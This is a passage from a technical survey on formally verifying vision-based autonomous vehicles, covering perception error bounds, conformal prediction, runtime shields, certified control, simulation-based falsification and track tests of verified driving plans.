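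But the laps were at full strength, where the average was inside the limit, so something else must explain the failures on the road. The averaging probably hid short, large errors. The limit is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers about three and a half minutes of driving. If the error were five times the limit at 13 consecutive views, about 190 m of road, and zero elsewhere, the average would be only half the limit. By the same formula, the car would use up its lane budget in 0.8 seconds. The fog result also depends on the fitted constant T, and a value 1% smaller would bring 1.01 back inside the limit.

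Blended images also differ from thinner fog. If full fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant lane marking, fog of half the density lets through 10%, but a half-and-half blend of the clear and foggy images shows the marking at about half its clear contrast. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical fog formula, which matched CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the rendered fog. They left out rain because blending two fixed images does not capture its randomness. They plan to run simulated drives at the intermediate strengths.

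### Replacing the camera with a model

The blended images show the road only from fixed positions. A proof about a whole manoeuvre needs an image for every position the car might drift into. Katz and colleagues generate such images for an aircraft with a conditional generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two free numbers that stand for everything else in the scene. Joining it to the steering network gives a single network with 4 inputs instead of the steering network's 128.

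The analysis divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounds the steering in each, and follows the cells forward in time. An aircraft that starts almost anywhere on the runway with a small heading error stays on the runway and comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. At first they could not prove any cell safe, not even for a nearly stationary car 60 m away. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, in which a slow car moves a few centimetres, but the analysis rounds its position outward to whole cells 0.6 m long. The analysis therefore had to allow for the car advancing a full cell at every step and eventually reaching the stopped vehicle.

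When it rounded only after every third step, the method proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulation had found 3,463 unsafe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Slowing the controller from 20 to 5 decisions a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the car then braked slightly worse. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) decided every cell of the original problem and more than 80% of the cells in a version with colour images.

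Researchers disagree about how the generator should represent variation. The free numbers in an adversarial generator have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a given range of them covers. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the extremes produced odd images. Geng and colleagues remove the free numbers, so each position has exactly one image. This gives much tighter bounds but allows no variation in lighting. Akinwande and colleagues replace them with physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions.

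Other models derive the image from geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), which studies an aircraft approaching a runway, rewrites the equations of a simple pinhole camera as a ReLU network. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign, and certifies a bound on the error in the camera's estimated position. The sign must be fully visible, and the real image may differ from the ideal one in only a limited number of pixels. A dirty or half-hidden sign can violate these conditions. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images a moving camera could see in a three-dimensional scene reconstructed from photographs.

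All these proofs cover the images that the model can produce. They hold on the road only if the network reacts to each real image as it does to some image the model can produce. Katz and colleagues test part of this by measuring the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the nearest image the generator can make. But those training images came from a flight simulator and show 200 m of one runway, so the test does not cover other runways or other weather.

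In the braking study by Geng and colleagues, the brake commands on generated and simulator images differ by 2.5% of full braking on average. If the difference always had the same sign, it would shift the car by up to half a metre over the two seconds, and the proof does not include this error. The specification requires the car to stop within 3.5 m of the obstacle without touching it, so half a metre could turn a proved stop into a collision.

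### Shrinking the network or shielding it

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, write that the perception networks of complex autonomous systems can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic networks. A network with a billion parameters is about 27,000 times larger than the braking network that Geng and colleagues verified, which has about 37,000. Simulation-based searches for failures have handled networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

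One approach is to make the verified network small. Ghalan and colleagues train a large network first, then train a smaller one to imitate it. On the highway, this cut the number of ReLU units from about 107,000 to between 5,000 and 15,000. On the arterial, the smaller network that handles all four conditions still needed 101,888, almost as many as the large one. The other approach is to leave the large network unverified and check each of its decisions against a proved rule.

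Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried both on a challenge problem about motorway driving in a single lane. The network receives the positions and speeds of the cars, not images, and chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues first proved in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the section on machine-checked proofs, which actions keep the ego vehicle from ever hitting the car ahead. They then used this rule in three ways:

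- A monitor replaces any unsafe action with a fallback, here braking.
- A shield picks the action that the network rates highest among the safe ones.
- A verifier checks in advance whether the network chooses a safe action in every state from which a crash is avoidable.

Suppose the network rates accelerating highest and holding speed second, and only accelerating is unsafe. The monitor brakes, while the shield holds speed.

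The verifier failed to prove the first network safe and returned 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour in 3.6 hours. Simulations started in those regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. The cars in the training simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn the right response. In 1,000 further runs behind a hard-braking car, all from states where a crash was avoidable, the network alone crashed in 99.6%, but it never crashed with the monitor or the shield.

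Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with frequent emergency braking and shrank it to two layers of 16 neurons. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes that the tests had missed. Some of these crashes happened even with full braking, although the theorem rules such crashes out. Most of those disappeared when the simulator took smaller time steps, so they came from numerical error in the simulator.

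The work also exposed a mismatch between the simulator and its written specification. In the default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when the network chooses to brake. A proof about the written specification does not hold for that car, so Prebet and colleagues had to change the setting and retrain the network.

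A shield works for a network of any size, since it checks only the chosen action. The reachability checks on a language model's suggestions, described earlier, use the same idea. But a shield needs the distance and speed of the car ahead, and in a real car those come from another, unverified neural network. If the measured distance is longer than the true distance, the shield can permit a collision, as the proved rule did in the earlier lorry example. Mitra and colleagues describe a shielding method for learning from images that therefore assumes the object detector places every relevant object within a fixed distance of its true position. This error bound has to come from measurements, either as a perception contract or through conformal prediction.

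## Error bounds for perception estimated from data

Engineers estimate the errors of perception software by running it on data with known correct answers. They then prove the controller safe for errors of the size they recorded. Unlike proofs that analyze the network itself, this method works for a network of any size or structure because it uses only the outputs.

### How much error the controller can bear

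A perception contract is a bound on perception error within which the controller is provably safe. The bound can vary with the true state. Mitra and colleagues split the safety argument into two parts. For correctness, engineers prove that the controller is safe if every error stays within the contract. For conformance, they test whether the network's errors do stay within it, because a proof would need a formula for the images each true state can produce.

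Suppose the middle of a car must stay within 0.85 metres of the lane centre. The car is d metres left of the centre, but the network estimates this distance as d + e, where e is its error. At each step the controller moves the car right by a fifth of the estimated distance, so the next position is 0.8d − 0.2e. The car stays in its lane if this number lies between −0.85 and 0.85.

On the centre line, the controller can tolerate an error of 4.25 m in either direction. When the car is 85 cm left of the centre, the network's estimate of that distance can be at most 85 cm too low. A larger error would put the estimated position right of the centre, and the controller would steer the car out of the lane. A car that starts in its lane stays there if every error is within the limit for the car's true position.

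Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, computed such limits for a simulated electric car. LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings, estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the true state. This captures any bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
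3. Compute the largest radius around the predicted output within which no output makes the controller break the invariant.
4. Count how many outputs on new images fall within that radius.

Their invariant was stricter than staying in the lane, because it never let the car's tracking error, which combines position and heading, grow. In the example above, a car 5 cm left of the centre could then tolerate an understatement of only 5 cm. The limits shrink to almost nothing near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest, so few of the network's outputs met them there. With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90% of outputs met the limits in several other cells. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because they sampled the test images evenly across situations that a real car would not meet equally often.

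*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the invariant so that small tracking errors may grow up to a threshold. It also replaces the radius with a more flexible logical formula. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that accepts all the tolerable outputs seen so far, and a solver then looks for an output that the formula accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner uses it as a counterexample in the next attempt.

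The car drove at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) in a 4 m lane. Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images to build the contracts and 800 simulated 20-second drives to test them. The table gives the results for contracts stated only in terms of the difference between the true and estimated values.

| | Strict invariant | Relaxed invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Regions where every training image was tolerable | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
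| Contracts found in those regions | 18 | 30 |
| Test outputs classified correctly in those regions | 90.4% | 99.9% |

The remaining 0.1% in the last row should be harmless outputs that the contract rejects, because a proved contract rejects every output that would break the invariant. The figure shows that the contracts are not needlessly strict, but it does not measure how often LaneNet violates them. In ten regions, some training images led to a violation even under the relaxed invariant. Astorga and colleagues say that the system is evidently not safe with its current network. When the car is at the edge of the road and facing away from the lane, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road.

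A contract can also reveal errors that happen to do no harm. In one image, the car was in the right-hand lane of three, but LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. At low speed the resulting steering did not break the invariant, so a monitor that checked only the car's position would have missed the error. The contract rejected the output because the same mistake breaks the invariant at higher speed.

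### Correcting an estimate during the drive

Checking a contract requires the true state, which a car on the road doesn't have. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead use the contract to compute the set of true states that could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. If a network's distance estimates are always within 10% of the true distance and it reports 40 m, the true distance is between 36.4 and 44.4 m, so the controller brakes as if it were 36.4 m.

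They prove that this keeps the car safe under two conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. Braking for a car ahead usually meets the second condition, but steering may not, because if the set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge could take the car over the other.

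Miao and colleagues learned the sets from 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, then tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car following another along a lane. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios.

| Source of the controller's input | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| true state from the simulator | 54 |
| neural networks | 9 |
| neural networks with correction | 42 |

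The networks alone were safe only in clear weather. Miao and colleagues chose the other five weather conditions, with different amounts of fog and rain, because they were extreme. In the scenarios that only the method made safe, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect sensing. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the learned set at some point. In scenarios not used for training, the learned set contained the true state for 91.2% of readings.

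### Controllers built from a detector's error rates

A margin in metres does not cover missed objects or wrong classes, so engineers use a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the software reports each class for each true class. Dividing the counts for each true class by their total gives the probability of each report. These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute how likely the system is to meet a rule. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses this method for a controller that treats every reading as true.

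Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) compute the controller itself in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. In their main example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints. At each one, a neural network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another moving object, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The table gives the network's results on 49,000 test samples, where "confident" means at least 80% confidence.

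| True situation | Alarm, confident | Alarm, unsure | Clear, unsure | Clear, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collision course | 2,302 | 2,786 | 353 | 180 |
| no collision course | 1,266 | 8,447 | 8,571 | 25,095 |

The model assumes that another object is nearby in 80% of checks and on a collision course in a quarter of those, and that the robot meets a new situation after each wait. If the robot goes whenever the network reports "clear", it collides at 2.8% of waypoints and waits 0.46 times on average. If it goes only when the network is also confident, it collides at 1.2% and waits 0.81 times. The method automatically searches for controllers that keep the probability of a collision-free trip at 90% or more and offer the best trade-offs between collisions and time. Calinescu and colleagues also used the method in simulation for a system that keeps the driver of a partly automated car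 attentive.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle, and its detector has three readings left before it is too late to brake. The car brakes at the first detection, so it crashes only if the detector misses the vehicle in all three. The table gives the crash probability if misses are independent and if 80% of misses are followed by another miss.

| Miss rate per reading | Crash probability, independent misses | Crash probability, repeated misses |
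|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4% |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 0.64% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.064% |

Repeated misses are plausible because successive images of the same vehicle look almost identical. With repeated misses, the crash probability at a miss rate of 1% is still 0.13%, even with ten readings instead of three. An engineer can add a state to the Markov chain that records whether the last reading was a miss, but its probabilities must be estimated from recorded sequences, because the confusion matrix counts each image separately.

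A single matrix also hides differences between situations, since a detector may rarely miss a pedestrian 10 m away but often miss one 80 m away. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that uses a separate matrix for each range of distances between a car and the pedestrian it is approaching.

### Allowing for error in the error rates

The miss rate is an estimate. If a detector misses none of 300 stopped vehicles, its measured miss rate is zero, and a plain Markov chain that uses this rate gives a crash probability of zero. But a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would also miss none in 300 independent tests about 5% of the time.

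An interval Markov model replaces each probability with a range, here 0 to 1%, and the model checker computes the worst result over those ranges. With three independent readings, the worst crash probability is 1 in a million. But all the ranges have to be right at the same time. If the model has 20 of them and the engineer wants 95% confidence overall, the union bound requires 99.75% confidence in each. The range after 300 tests without a miss then widens to about 0 to 2%, and the worst crash probability rises to about 8 in a million. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of aircraft taxiing in which confidence intervals are computed for the perception model to make the analysis sounder.

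Engineers can also compare the ranges with later test results. If the miss rate measured in another city falls outside the model's range, the proof does not carry over to that city.

### Conformal prediction

Hsieh and colleagues report how often the network met their limits in tests, but *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) objects that their method gives no formal bound on how often the network will meet them in future. Conformal prediction gives such a bound for a single new reading and, unlike the Gaussian margins described earlier, assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

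An engineer measures n errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. The method assumes that the measured errors and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, so the probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest measured error is at least k/(n + 1). For a coverage of 1 − α, the engineer uses the k-th smallest measured error as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

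Suppose there are 19 errors, and the two largest are 1.1 m and 2.4 m. The 90% bound is the 18th smallest error, 1.1 m, and the 95% bound is the 19th, 2.4 m. A 99% bound would require a 20th error, so 19 examples are too few. In general, k cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1.

| Permitted failure rate | Fewest calibration examples |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
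| 1 in 100 million | 99,999,999 |

Collecting 100 million readings at ten per second would take 116 days of non-stop driving, but readings a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. If only one reading per second were usable, collection would take more than three years. An engineer would also need the true state for each reading.

With 999 examples, the error bound is the largest error in the calibration set, and the 99.9% coverage is an average over all the sets the engineer might have drawn. In about 37% of those sets, the bound covers less than 99.9% of future readings. To be 95% sure that the bound covers at least 99.9%, the engineer needs 2,995 examples.

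### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

Coverage is also an average over situations. If 95% of readings come from daytime, when the bound always holds, and the rest come from night, when it fails for one reading in five, coverage is 99% overall but only 80% at night. Engineers can compute a separate bound for night if they have enough night-time examples, but its coverage is still an average over all night-time conditions.

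A proof about the five-second lane change needs the bound to hold at all 50 readings. For a total risk of 1 in 1,000, the union bound requires at least 49,999 examples. Alternatively, the engineer can record whole manoeuvres and take the largest error in each. In that case 999 independent manoeuvres are enough, no matter how the errors within one manoeuvre depend on each other. However, the proof then applies a bound that has to cover the worst moment of the manoeuvre to every moment.

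*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this waste by letting the bound depend on the vehicle's state. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, so a bound that suits fast driving is too large for slow driving. The method divides the states into regions and computes a conformal bound for each from recorded runs. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, chooses regions that keep the bounds tight. The regions can have different confidence levels, as long as the whole run keeps the level the user set.

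The software then computes reachable sets, using the error bound of whichever region the vehicle is in. It does this before the drive and over true states, so the vehicle never has to work out its own region. A reachable set that spans several regions splits into one branch per region. The software merges overlapping branches to keep their number manageable, which makes the sets slightly larger.

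Geng and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard control problem, a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb a hill. One neural network estimates the state from images and another controls the car. The other task uses a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar and a conventional controller. In both, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with an earlier conformal method whose bounds vary with time instead of state, which is harder to beat than a single bound for all states and times. The guarantee holds with the chosen confidence for runs that start from the same distribution of states as the recorded ones.

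### When the road differs from the data

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure errors under one set of conditions and the car then drives under another. Exchangeability fails when fog, a new city or denser traffic makes large errors more common. For example, if errors in clear weather follow a bell curve and a bound covers 99.9% of them, the same bound covers only 90% when fog doubles the spread.

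The car's controller can also cause such a shift. An engineer might measure errors while a careful driver keeps the car within 20 cm of the lane centre, then install a controller that lets it drift by 80 cm. The camera then records the lane from positions that are rare in the data. If the engineer measures the errors again and adjusts the controller to the new bound, the car drives differently and the measurements are out of date again.

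Geng and colleagues avoid this circularity by recording runs with the final controller in place, but any change to the controller requires new runs. Contracts depend less on which states the controller visits, because engineers test each cell of states separately. However, the engineers must also collect images from states that a good driver avoids, such as 1.2 m off centre and pointing out of the lane, which is easy in a simulator but dangerous in traffic.

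Engineers can allow for changes in the surroundings by calibrating the bound to a higher coverage than they need. If new conditions change the probability of any event by at most δ, coverage falls by at most δ. If δ is 0.05%, a bound calibrated for 99.95% still covers 99.9%, but the minimum number of examples rises from 999 to 1,999. If δ is 0.1% or more, this method cannot guarantee 99.9% coverage, however many examples engineers collect. Estimating δ also requires data from the new conditions, which engineers may not have.

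*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate error model for each condition, such as a type of weather. Each condition needs its own data, and unanticipated conditions have no model. A car that selects a model while driving must also recognise the current condition, which is another perception task that can go wrong.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan, 2025) re-estimates the confusion matrix during operation from a window of recent data, and recomputes the controller when the error rates have changed. The network cannot make predictions while its parameters are being updated, so the robot needs redundant components that work in parallel. The method also needs correct labels for recent readings. A car could get some of these in hindsight, for instance when it detects at 30 m a vehicle that it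 missed at 80 m, but it would get none for an object that it never detected. The old controller also stays in use until enough errors have accumulated.

Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that builds a contract for a wide range of conditions, then narrows the range and tries again if correctness or conformance fails. Li, Ji and colleagues use this idea to look for the lighting conditions in which a vision-based aircraft landing system remains stable. A car restricted in this way must stop or hand over control when conditions leave the range. To do so it must be able to measure those conditions, which is easy for light levels but not for an unfamiliar style of road marking.

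### Evidence that the road is clear

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes an architecture that does not rely on an error rate for the detector. A small monitor stands between the main software and the car's steering and brakes. Before each action, the main software must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if needed, a claim based on them, such as "no obstacle within 50 m". The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among them but not alter them.

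A lidar reading is direct evidence that the line to the point of reflection is clear, because the light travelled straight along it. If the readings cover the whole cross-section of the path densely enough, no obstacle above a certain size can fit between them. To rule out an object 30 cm wide at 50 m, neighbouring beams must be at most 0.34 degrees apart.

If the detector misses a clearly visible car, that car still blocks the lidar beams. The main software then has no readings from behind the car to put in the certificate, so the monitor rejects the action.

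In certified control, the main software selects lidar readings, leaving out snowflakes, and the monitor only checks whether the selected readings are dense enough. This keeps the algorithm for reliably recognising snowflakes, which is complicated and hard to verify, out of the monitor. Without such an algorithm, a monitor that interpreted the lidar data itself and braked for every nearby reflection would brake for snowflakes, and one that braked only when at least 10% of the beams hit something close could miss a motorcycle. Jackson and colleagues implemented the scheme on a race car and formally verified the lidar check.

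The density rule is geometric, so it holds in a new city as well as in the old one. However, the engineer still has to trust the sensors, and a mirror-like surface can deflect a beam so that the reported distance is too long. In heavy rain or fog, too few beams may return from the road ahead to fill a certificate, and the car then has to slow down or stop even if the road is empty. Lane markings do not block light, so lane-keeping needs another kind of evidence. Jackson and colleagues described certificates for it but had not yet formally verified them.

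A certificate also applies only to the moment when its sensor readings were taken. A car beside the path can be in it a second later, so the planner still needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which still come from the detector.

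## Tests in simulation and on closed tracks

Engineers need tests to find out whether a model matches the car. A test runs the actual software, sometimes in a real car, and checks whether the drive followed the rule. It covers only the cases that someone runs, so engineers look for ways to pick cases likely to fail.

### Searching a scenario for failures

Falsification is an automatic search for a drive that breaks a formal rule. The engineer describes a scenario with a few adjustable numbers, such as the moment a pedestrian starts to cross, and writes the rule in temporal logic. Software picks values, simulates the drive and computes a robustness score, which is negative if the drive broke the rule. A small positive score means the drive nearly broke the rule, so a search algorithm can try similar values next.

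*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses two tools for testing in simulation. Scenic is a programming language for describing traffic scenes, and it allows a quantity to have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. VerifAI draws cases from the Scenic program, runs them in a simulator and records which ones break a specified rule.

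In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and then walks on. Three numbers vary, and every value in each range is equally likely:

- the pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car
- the pedestrian walks 4 to 7 m before hesitating
- the hesitation lasts 1 to 3 seconds

The simulated car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system, in a digital copy of a real test site. The rule, G(distance > 2.5 m), requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart at all times. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so the rule leaves about 40 cm between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

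VerifAI ran 1,294 cases, and 2% of them (about 26) broke the rule. The violations followed no simple pattern in the three numbers, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

Even if all 1,294 cases had passed, that would not have proved that the car always obeys the rule. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only when each of the three numbers lies in one particular tenth of its range. A random case then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the collision, and there is a 27% chance that none of the 1,294 cases would produce it. Passing every case would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.23% of cases break the rule. This bound would apply only to the simulator and the ranges the engineer chose, which may not match how often real pedestrians hesitate.

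A violation found by falsification is definite for the simulated car, whereas a failed proof may only mean that the bounds were too loose, as in the fog and braking studies. Engineers can also study the drive that produced the violation and try it on a track.

Scenic programs specify how each scene runs, while newer tools start from a description of what should happen. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description such as "one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another and ends up ahead of it in the same lane". A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits, a motion planner turns it into a simulated drive, and a monitor keeps the drive only if it matches the description. This takes minutes per scenario. Engineers still have to run their own driving software in the resulting scenes.

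### Twenty-three runs at GoMentum Station

Fremont and colleagues then tested seven of their simulated cases at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In simulation, the car had broken the rule in two of them. Three were marginal, meaning they had passed but were close to cases that failed. The other two were surrounded by cases that passed.

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with lidar, cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. It ran Apollo 3.5, released in January 2019, the newest version the hardware supported, so the results describe that software rather than current systems. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so an operator started it by hand at the end of a countdown.

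| Case | Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | unsafe | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | marginal | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | marginal | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | marginal | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
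| S1 | safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe broke the rule, and 14 of the 15 predicted to be safe kept it. In the first run of F1, the car hit the dummy.

The simulation worked well for finding failures. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs, so driving all 1,294 cases would have taken 52 half-days of driving. If random cases failed on the track as rarely as in simulation, 25 runs would have produced half a failure on average. However, Fremont and colleagues did not drive any random cases for comparison, and eight runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since they fit any true rate between about 24% and 91%.

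The simulation was much worse at predicting distances. M3 had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven cases, yet on the track the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy. M1 had the smallest simulated distance of the five cases that passed, and on the track the car never came closer than 7 m. In repeated runs of M2, the closest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m. Small differences in timing probably decided whether the car yielded early or kept moving, which would change it by many metres.

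### Why the car came too close

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings in Apollo's visualisation tool and assigned a likely cause to each of the six unsafe runs. In one, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner alternated between yielding and going first.

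Of the earlier methods, a check against every permitted movement of the pedestrian would not have relied on the wrong prediction and could have rejected the plans to go first. But these methods need the pedestrian to be in the state estimate, so they would not have helped in the run with the missed detection, the only run that ended in a collision.

By that count, one in six failures was a perception failure, but the replay may undercount these. A distance or speed estimate that jumps from frame to frame could also make a planner change its decision, and in a replay this might look like bad planning.

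### How far the real drive was from the simulated one

A proof about a simulated car would carry over to the real one if their trajectories were known to stay close enough. Comparing their positions at the same time measures this closeness poorly. If two cars follow the same path at 10 m/s and one is half a second behind, they are always 5 m apart, although they drive almost identically.

The Skorokhod distance allows for such delays. Let x(t) and y(t) be the positions of the two cars at time t. A retiming r stretches or compresses one car's timeline without changing the order of events. For each retiming, take the larger of two numbers:

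- the largest time shift, |r(t) − t|, in seconds
- the largest remaining gap, |x(r(t)) − y(t)|, in metres

The Skorokhod distance is the smallest value any retiming can give. For the two cars above, it is at most 0.5, because a half-second shift makes the drives match.

Suppose a simulated car always stays at least 4 m from a parked van, and the Skorokhod distance between the simulated and real drives is at most 1. Every position of the real car is then within 1 m of some position of the simulated car, so the real car stays at least 3 m from the van. Time limits loosen too, so if the simulated car clears a junction within 10 seconds with a metre to spare, the real car clears it within 11. Any temporal-logic rule carries over in this way, with its distances and times loosened according to the Skorokhod distance. For a rule about a moving pedestrian, the pedestrian's simulated and real movements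 must also match.

Fremont and colleagues measured the Skorokhod distance between the real and simulated car for four track runs with accurate position logs. They simulated each run five times using the dummy's actual timing and averaged the results. The distances were 5.05, 5.08, 5.85 and 10.88. Even with the smallest of these and a pedestrian who stood still, the simulated car would have to stay 7.55 m away to guarantee 2.5 m on the track. The simulated car came closer than 6 m in all seven selected cases. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

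The large values come from the worst moments of each drive. A related measure that averages over the whole drive gave only 0.90 to 1.39. The simulated car turned visibly more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

A better road model would not remove the whole gap, because five simulations of the same case differed from one another by 1.11 to 3.67 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

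A smaller measured gap would not be enough for a proof either, because a proof requires an upper limit on the gap that holds for every drive it covers. Each measured drive shows only that the largest gap is at least as big as the one observed. Engineers could estimate a limit with conformal prediction, as they do for perception errors, but the same restrictions would apply.

### Driving verified plans

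Other track tests have checked whether a car can carry out plans proved safe. Althoff and Dolan tested their double lane changes at Robot City, a former steel site in Pittsburgh, with a car from Carnegie Mellon University. The car drove the manoeuvre 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface, with a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s².

Althoff and Dolan plotted the recorded motion together with the reachable set they had computed for the car. The recordings from the two surfaces formed two distinct groups, and the researchers expect more variation at other sites and in other weather. The reachable set depends on limits for the disturbances a road can cause, and they left for future work the extensive test drives needed to confirm those limits.

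The car measured its own position with satellite and inertial sensors, so the test included real noise in that estimate. Althoff and Dolan made the other road users virtual to avoid the risk of a real crash, so they had to choose the position errors for those road users.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series to test fail-safe trajectories, the emergency manoeuvres that the car keeps in reserve. They describe three scenes in detail.

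| Scene | On the track | Supplied by software | Emergency manoeuvre | Highest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stationary car in the lane | foam car | nothing | brake to a standstill | not reported |
| car cuts in and brakes hard | nothing | the whole car | swerve onto the shoulder | 4.1 m/s² |
| pedestrian steps into the lane | foam figure at the roadside | the pedestrian's movement | swerve into the left lane, then stop | 4.8 m/s² |

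For the first scene, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and swerved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car. The verification software let the planner drive for seven seconds, until the last moment the car could still stop safely, and then braked to a standstill just in front of the foam car.

In the second scene, the other car started about 45 m ahead in the next lane, moved into the BMW's lane and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, began to swerve after 3.25 seconds. In the third scene, Pek and Althoff had the pedestrian step into the lane at the last moment when an emergency manoeuvre was still possible, so that the car had to swerve.

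The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, which supports the method's assumption that a real car can follow plans computed with simplified equations of motion. However, the planner may use up to 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and no experiment went above 4.8 m/s². The experiments therefore do not show how well the car follows a plan near the limit, where simplified equations are usually least accurate.

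The experiments tested planning and control much more than sensing. The car that cut in existed only as an entry in the BMW's environment model, its software's list of surrounding objects, so the sensors could neither miss it nor mismeasure its speed. The sensors detected the foam pedestrian, but software supplied its movement. Only the foam car was a physical object whose actual motion matched the model, and it was stationary. Pek and Althoff could stage only simple scenes, so they also ran the method on recordings of commuter traffic near Munich.

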